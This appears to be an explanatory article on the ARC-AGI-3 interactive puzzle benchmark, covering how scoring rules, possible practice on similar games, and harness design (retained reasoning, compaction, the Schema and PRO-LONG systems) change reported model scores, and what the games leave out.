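At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best human result, and the score for each level was capped at 100%. By late April, ARC Prize had switched to the median human result and raised the cap to 115%. One reason was that, in at least one level, matching the best player required a lucky early choice. ARC Prize estimates that the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI systems.

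The instructions changed around the start of June. The prompt printed in the technical paper tells the model that its goal is to win and that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new wording that explicitly invites the model to carry information forward. The change could matter a great deal because a model that replies with only the name of an action has no notes from that turn to use later. In September, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* described the standard setup as carrying forward the notes a model chooses to keep.

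Spending also grew. Opus 4.8 exceeded the Foundation's $10,000 limit for testing, and the Foundation said it would set a firm maximum for each game. Three months later, the Foundation spent more than $20,000 on Astra's best run. A higher limit helps any model that would otherwise be cut off before finishing a game.

These changes make the March and April scores hard to compare exactly with later ones, but they are unlikely to explain most of the increase. The scoring change accounted for about half a point, and the new instructions were already in place when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* calls the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% the like-for-like comparison, because both scores come from the standard setup. OpenAI disputed that this setup was fair to its models, but unfairness would not explain why a later OpenAI model did so much better in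 it.

### Had the models practiced on similar games?

A model might also have improved because its developer trained it on similar games. The human baseline includes the moves people make to learn how a game works, and training on games with similar rules can reduce the number of these moves a model needs.

The Foundation saw signs of such preparation in its earlier benchmarks, whose puzzles represent colors by numbers. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct color for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt did not mention the benchmark or explain what the numbers meant. To make preparation harder, the Foundation gave ARC-AGI-3's private games largely different mechanics from the public ones. It also tries to keep systems built for the benchmark off its official leaderboard. But it cannot inspect a closed model's training data, and a company could generate thousands of practice games.

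Systems built for these games can do well with much less general knowledge. A small network from the company Tufa Labs won a preview competition in the summer of 2025, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. It learned to predict which actions would change the picture, then explored in search of a winning sequence. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs also won the 2026 competition, with 72.56%. The designers of such systems may have done much of the generalizing themselves.

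Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games, Witness, offers some evidence about the general models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, about the same as Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and that its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

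Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Both could be true, since a model that has practiced on thousands of varied games may get better at exploring in general and also know many common mechanics in advance. To separate the two effects, researchers would need games with new kinds of rules and information about training that companies rarely publish.

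### Games that people play for fun

ARC-AGI-3 excludes anything that resembles an existing game, while other benchmarks test whether models can handle the variety of games people choose to play. AI GameStore, introduced in early 2026, uses language models and human reviewers to build new versions of popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam. The best models scored less than 10% of the human average on most of its first 100 games. On PlayerBench, another broad game test, the best models reached about 60% progress in November 2026.

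These percentages measure different things. AI GameStore compares a model's points with those of an average player, while ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a model takes with the number taken by people who succeeded. PlayerBench measures progress through a game, so a score of 60% on it does not mean that models play its games about as well as Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games in September. A good score on familiar kinds of games is also weaker evidence that a model could cope with an entirely new rule.

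### What the games leave out

ARC Prize did not claim that GPT-6 Astra's results amounted to human-level general intelligence. It described the ARC-AGI-3 games as "deterministic" and "closed-ended" and said they do not represent the complexity of the real world.

In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one clear observation can rule out a theory. A robot can't learn as quickly about a door that opens on only some pushes, and ARC-AGI-3 does not test that kind of learning.

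The games also don't advance until the player acts, so they lack the time pressure that people faced in Botos and colleagues' study. A player can undo moves in some games and restart a level after a mistake, but a household robot that drops a vase can't undo the mistake or start over.

"Closed-ended" means that a designer chose a definite win condition for each level in advance. The player has to discover that condition, which is harder than following an instruction, but reaching the next level confirms that the guess was good enough. A robot trying to work out what its owner wants from an unhappy look at the kitchen gets no such confirmation. It may clean the counters when the owner was worried about a leak, and the owner may want something else tomorrow.

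The games also do not require ideas that their designers had not thought of, since every level has a solution that the designers built in and at least two people found. Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require players to invent something instead of finding it.

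## How memory and tools change the results

A score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on both the model and its harness, the software that shows the model the screen, passes its moves to the game and controls what it can still read from earlier turns. Some harnesses also let the model write and run code. When researchers run the same model in two harnesses, its weights don't change, so a large and repeatable difference in score must come from the harness. Several such comparisons from the second half of 2026 help explain why models scored close to zero that spring.

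### What the official harness threw away

OpenAI ran one of these comparisons in July 2026 because it found its own model's score puzzling. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but scored only 7.8% on small puzzle games. OpenAI traced much of the low score to two features of the official harness.

The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still read its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and inferences behind them.

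The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 42 screens. After a hundred moves, it no longer contained the model's first experiments, including those that had shown how the controls worked.

OpenAI replaced both features with *retained reasoning* and *compaction*. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in its input from one move to the next. When the history gets too long, compaction replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from there. Together, the two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also produced about a sixth as much text, partly because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before every move.

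The Decoder reports that OpenAI compared this result with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But OpenAI's result comes from the public games, which ARC Prize deliberately made easier than the semi-private ones used for Opus 5's score. According to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and about 1.5% on the semi-private ones. OpenAI's comparison therefore doesn't show which model was better.

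Chollet replied that official scores cannot use harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer can use, if testers report them and the cost. He conceded that this could make comparisons between companies less even.

### One model, two sets of scores

By September, ARC Prize was reporting both kinds of test. Its Standard harness carries forward only a model's own notes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own features for retaining reasoning and compacting long histories. ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in both, on the semi-private games and at six levels of reasoning effort:

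| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

ARC Prize's headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are from the best run in each harness. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, a slightly smaller gap.

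The most surprising result is in the bottom row, where the adapter raised the score by 61.5 points even with reasoning turned off. If the model wrote no private reasoning at that setting, there was none to retain, so compaction or some other difference between the harnesses must explain the gain. The adapter was also cheaper in every row. Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter on the games it solved in both harnesses.

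With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Leading models tended either to fail at a game or, once they understood it, to play it about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, because a machine might need far more exploration to solve a game, as brute-force programs still do.

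Astra's notes contained a shorthand it had made up for the games. In s5i5, a game about adjusting the lengths of colored parts, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record three steps of a plan. In other notes, it tracked the player's position, direction and load. ARC Prize had seen other models do this, but less precisely.

Later models have similar gaps. In the December results that Faisal reports, the adapter raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score from 70.3% to 100% and Gemini 4 Argon's from 49.8% to 97.5%. The two models' scores differ by 20.5 points when the models rely on their own notes and by 2.5 points with the adapter, although scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a difference.

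### Facts that a player cannot look up again

The adapter changes several things at once. In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) tried to separate them, starting with an artificial task in which an agent sees a fact early in an episode and needs it much later to choose among ten options. The agent can look the fact up again in some episodes but not in others.

OpenAI's small model gpt-6-luna made the right choice every time when it had the full history. Lencevicius then shortened the history so that it no longer included the fact the model needed. The model still succeeded in all 200 episodes when it could look the fact up, but in only 15 of 200 when it couldn't, which is close to chance. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the same trouble, but it declined to choose rather than guess.

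Inviting gpt-6-luna to write notes raised its success rate in the hard episodes to only 28.5%. Its notes contained the fact it would need later in 21.5% of those episodes, and it used the fact correctly in all of them. The model therefore failed mainly because it usually didn't write the fact down before knowing that it would matter.

Hidden rules are like these facts. The screen shows where the pieces are now, but not what happened when the player pressed a certain key fifty moves ago. A player who has forgotten can repeat the experiment, but this uses up actions and is sometimes no longer possible.

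Lencevicius also took four public ARC-AGI-3 games and moved Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash from the Standard harness to the adapter in stages:

| What happens to old turns | Does the harness invite notes? | Does it retain reasoning? | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It drops them (Standard) | Yes | No | 9.2% |
| A summary replaces them | Yes | No | 63.1% |
| A summary replaces them | No | No | 36.3% |
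| A summary replaces them (adapter) | No | Yes | 71.8% |

Using summaries instead of deletion closed 86% of the gap without retaining any private reasoning, which is consistent with Astra's high score with reasoning turned off. The exact percentage is uncertain because each average rests on one counted run per game, and Lencevicius chose games where the gap was large. In one game, two runs with the Standard harness scored 58% and 18%. Counting an earlier run of the same game in the third row would raise that row's average from 36.3% to 49.7%.

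### Writing the game as a program

A summary can still be wrong, and a model may go on trusting it for a hundred moves. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe a harness that makes such errors easier to catch. The model writes its theory of the game as a computer program, and the harness runs that program in a cycle of four steps:

1. *Hypothesize.* The model writes code that picks out objects on the screen and predicts what each action will do to them. Formally, (predicted screen, new internal state) = P(internal state, current screen, action). The internal state holds anything the screen doesn't show.
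2. *Certify.* The harness replays every action taken so far through the program and lists each prediction that differs from what happened. The program passes only if the list is empty.
3. *Plan.* The model names a goal, such as finishing the level or setting up an experiment. A search procedure tries out sequences of moves inside the program, which uses up no moves in the real game.
4. *Act.* The harness makes the planned moves one at a time and compares each result with the prediction. At the first mismatch, it cancels the rest of the plan and returns control to the model.

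On the third level of ls20, for example, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but the key turned blue. The check showed that the program accounted for 138 of the 139 moves so far. The model added a rule for the color change, and the new version accounted for all 139. The search then examined 795 distinct situations in the program and found a 15-move solution.

The cycle resembles that of the Explore-Model-Plan Agent, the theory-based program that learned small video games. But that agent's designers gave it a list of objects and a language for possible rules, whereas in Schema the language model has to determine what counts as an object and what form a rule might take.

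Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with each company's own coding harness, which lets a model keep notes and run code but doesn't impose this cycle.

| Model | Coding harness | Schema | Games completed with Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% | 22 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% | 24 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% | 25 of 25 |
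| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% | 25 of 25 |

In the official harness, the same models scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. General coding tools therefore accounted for much of the improvement, and Schema added another 34 to 41 points. Fable 5 completed all 183 levels with 57% as many actions as the human baseline.

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema one at a time to see which ones matter, testing Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the most human actions. The full system scored 72.9%. The score fell to 62.3% without the check against history, 59.2% without the planning tools, 58.8% when the model wrote its theory in prose, and 52.4% when the harness did not stop at the first mismatch. In ls20, the model without that stop treated a refueling station as reusable. The result of its first move contradicted this, but it made 42 more moves and ran out of energy.

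These differences may be partly chance. In the main experiment, Opus 4.8 with the full system averaged 84.8% on the same ten games, 12 points more than in this test. That gap is as large as the apparent effect of checking against history. The evidence that stopping at the first mismatch helps is stronger, because the effect was larger and the recorded moves show how it helps.

### Is 99% on the public games really 99%?

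Zeng and colleagues first announced a score of about 99% in July, based on combined results from two models. Opus 4.8 played every game, Fable 5 replayed those where Opus 4.8 scored below 80%, and the higher score counted. Keeping the better of two attempts tends to raise a score even when nothing else has improved. The September paper lists Fable 5 separately at 99.2%, so the result does not depend on combining two models.

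The choice of games is a bigger concern. Schema's scores all come from the 25 public games, since the Foundation does not release the others to outside researchers. According to a Stanford data page on *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize does not accept public-game scores as a measure of progress, because developers can tune their systems to those games. The models are unlikely to have memorized solutions to most of the games, because their training data ended before the full benchmark came out in March 2026, but the people who designed the harness could study every game.

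Results on two other benchmarks make it less likely that Schema works only on games its designers had studied. DiG-bench, which came out in August 2026, consists of text games with hidden rules. In one of them, the player asks whether strings of letters are acceptable and then takes a quiz. GPT-6 Astra, playing in Schema, learned that "a" was acceptable and guessed that strings had to end in "a". When the game rejected "ba", Astra guessed that they also had to start with "a". The game then accepted "ac", so Astra replaced both guesses with "more a's than b's", tried three more strings, and got all eight quiz questions right. At medium effort, Astra completed an average of 19.3 of the 21 public DiG-bench games in Schema and 8.7 in the basic harness. At maximum effort, the averages were closer, at 20.3 in Schema and 18.0 in the basic harness.

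MazeBench is a world of 256 connected rooms with 100 gems. Around action 2,600, Astra found that a player on ice keeps sliding until something stops it or the ice ends. About 25,000 actions later, it entered another room with ice and added the new layout to its program without changing the rule. Its search found a 38-move route to a gem, and every move went as predicted. This is a clear case of transfer, because a rule Astra learned in one place let it plan in another. Over the whole run, Astra collected 33 gems. The 50 best human players collected a median of 29, and the best of them collected 80.

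### A complete record and a way to search it

A harness can provide much of this benefit without prescribing a method. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) added little more than a log file to an ordinary coding agent. After every action, the harness logs the level, the score, the agent's plan, the action and the resulting screen, and it never summarizes or deletes anything. The agent can search this log with code, for instance to find each action that changed the score.

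With a limit of 500 actions per game, adding the log raised scores on the public games by an average of 18 points across three models. GPT-5.5's score rose from 24.0% to 41.2%. It scored 23.1% when it could only read the log, 27.2% when it also had a text-search tool, and 38.3% when it could also run Python. The log made no clear difference in games such as cd82, where the current screen shows most of what the player needs. It made a large difference in m0r0, a maze in which the player moves two blocks together. GPT-5.5 averaged 34.2% on m0r0 without the log and scored 100% in all five runs with it.

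In m0r0, the agent wrote its own simulator and searched it for routes of more than 50 moves, although its instructions didn't call for this. Schema's cycle is therefore a way to get a model to do reliably what it sometimes does unprompted. The log also costs less than Schema. With up to 2,000 actions per game, Fable 5 scored 94.6% for about $1,500. Fox and colleagues put the cost of Schema's retained runs from July at $6,447, not counting attempts discarded under its rerun rule.

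Entries in the Foundation's 2026 competition ran offline, so they could not use leading closed models. Tufa Labs won the first interim prize in June with The Duck, in which Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, plays by writing and running Python. According to ARC Prize, the model can inspect the board as a picture, as text or in segments. When its input fills up, The Duck drops the oldest messages, as the official harness did. The team reported that hand-made tools hurt the model's play and the gains came from images and better base models.

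Dries Smit of Tufa Labs told podcast host Tim Scarfe that the lab's 2025 winner, which relied on brute-force search, performed far worse once the organizers began to score action efficiency. The Duck's approach lasted longer. According to Lencevicius, all three winners of the second interim prize built on it. But one competitor who added features to a Duck-based system one at a time found that almost none improved results by more than the variation between runs.

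Tufa Labs' 72.56% in the final results comes from hidden games, so it is better evidence of generalization than a higher score on the public games. Its system, which is small enough to run offline, also scored higher than GPT-6 Astra did with the Standard harness in September, although the two played different sets of hidden games.

### Should the credit go to the model or the harness?

These results may mean that the models could already infer hidden rules and lacked only a usable memory. Zeng and colleagues come close to this view when they conclude that leading models have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments. Alternatively, the harness may do something the network can't do by itself.

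The unchanged weights favor the memory explanation for GPT-6 Astra. The adapter gives the model no rules, hints or search program, and it carries forward only what came from the game or from the model's own processing. Astra therefore worked out the rules, guessed the goals and planned its moves itself, and the Standard harness had kept much of that ability from showing.

But memory alone did not give earlier models high scores. GPT-5.6 Sol had both retained reasoning and compaction in OpenAI's test and still scored only 38.3%, on easier games than the ones on which Astra got a nearly perfect score two months later. GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% with a complete record and Python. So forgetting doesn't fully explain the failures that ARC Prize diagnosed in May. Opus 4.7, for example, kept its false theory about clicking in ka59 after the second level had contradicted it, and a better memory could have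 preserved that theory too. Schema's checks target this kind of error, which may be why they helped Opus 4.8 so much.

Even when a network's weights don't change, the system's ability can also depend on other software. In Schema, it comes from the model and ordinary code together. The code searches through hundreds of situations, and a network that had to imagine each of them might lose track, as reasoning models did in long Tower of Hanoi solutions. But the search would have been useless if the model hadn't discovered the rules, written them correctly and chosen the goal.

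The gap that remains with notes only is harder to interpret. Astra could write down anything, so one could say it failed at a real part of the task, deciding what will matter later. ARC Prize takes roughly this view and believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The experiments with gpt-6-luna support the idea that models are bad at choosing what to note. However, nobody tested people this way. Human players remember the reason for their last move without writing it down, so the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions in which people played.

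The comparison instead favors the model once it can run code, because ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. When Astra played the maze game tu93 in PRO-LONG, it wrote separate programs for finding routes, fighting guards and predicting patrols, and another to check its predictions. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of a model and its tools. A person with a laptop and a searchable record of every move would probably need fewer actions too, but no one has measured how many fewer. Of the results that beat the human baseline, Astra's with the adapter is therefore more informative about the model. Even with the adapter, though, Astra may have had exact records of past screens that no person could remember.

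### Few actions, much computation

Action efficiency counts only moves in the real game. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that every move used to test a rule therefore lowers the score, while running a script that tests the rule against recorded moves does not. An agent can look more efficient by running a thousand simulated moves to save one real move.

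That may be a good trade for a robot, which can break things by experimenting, but it makes the machine look economical when it isn't. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, compared with about $13 for a human tester. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a tester's brain used per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. The price of a commercial model also covers hardware, staff and profit, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that people use far less energy. Costs also varied widely between harnesses with similar scores. PRO-LONG cost about $60 per public game, and Schema cost at least $258.

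Neither the number of actions nor the dollar cost measures what the player knew beforehand. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, a system that has trained on thousands of similar games should get less credit for learning a new one in few moves. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had argued that reasoning models' performance was still tied to the knowledge their training covered. A harness can't remove that knowledge, and better memory may let a model make more use of it. Because the paired runs hold training constant, they are good experiments on memory and tools, but they can't show how much Astra had already learned about games of this kind in training.
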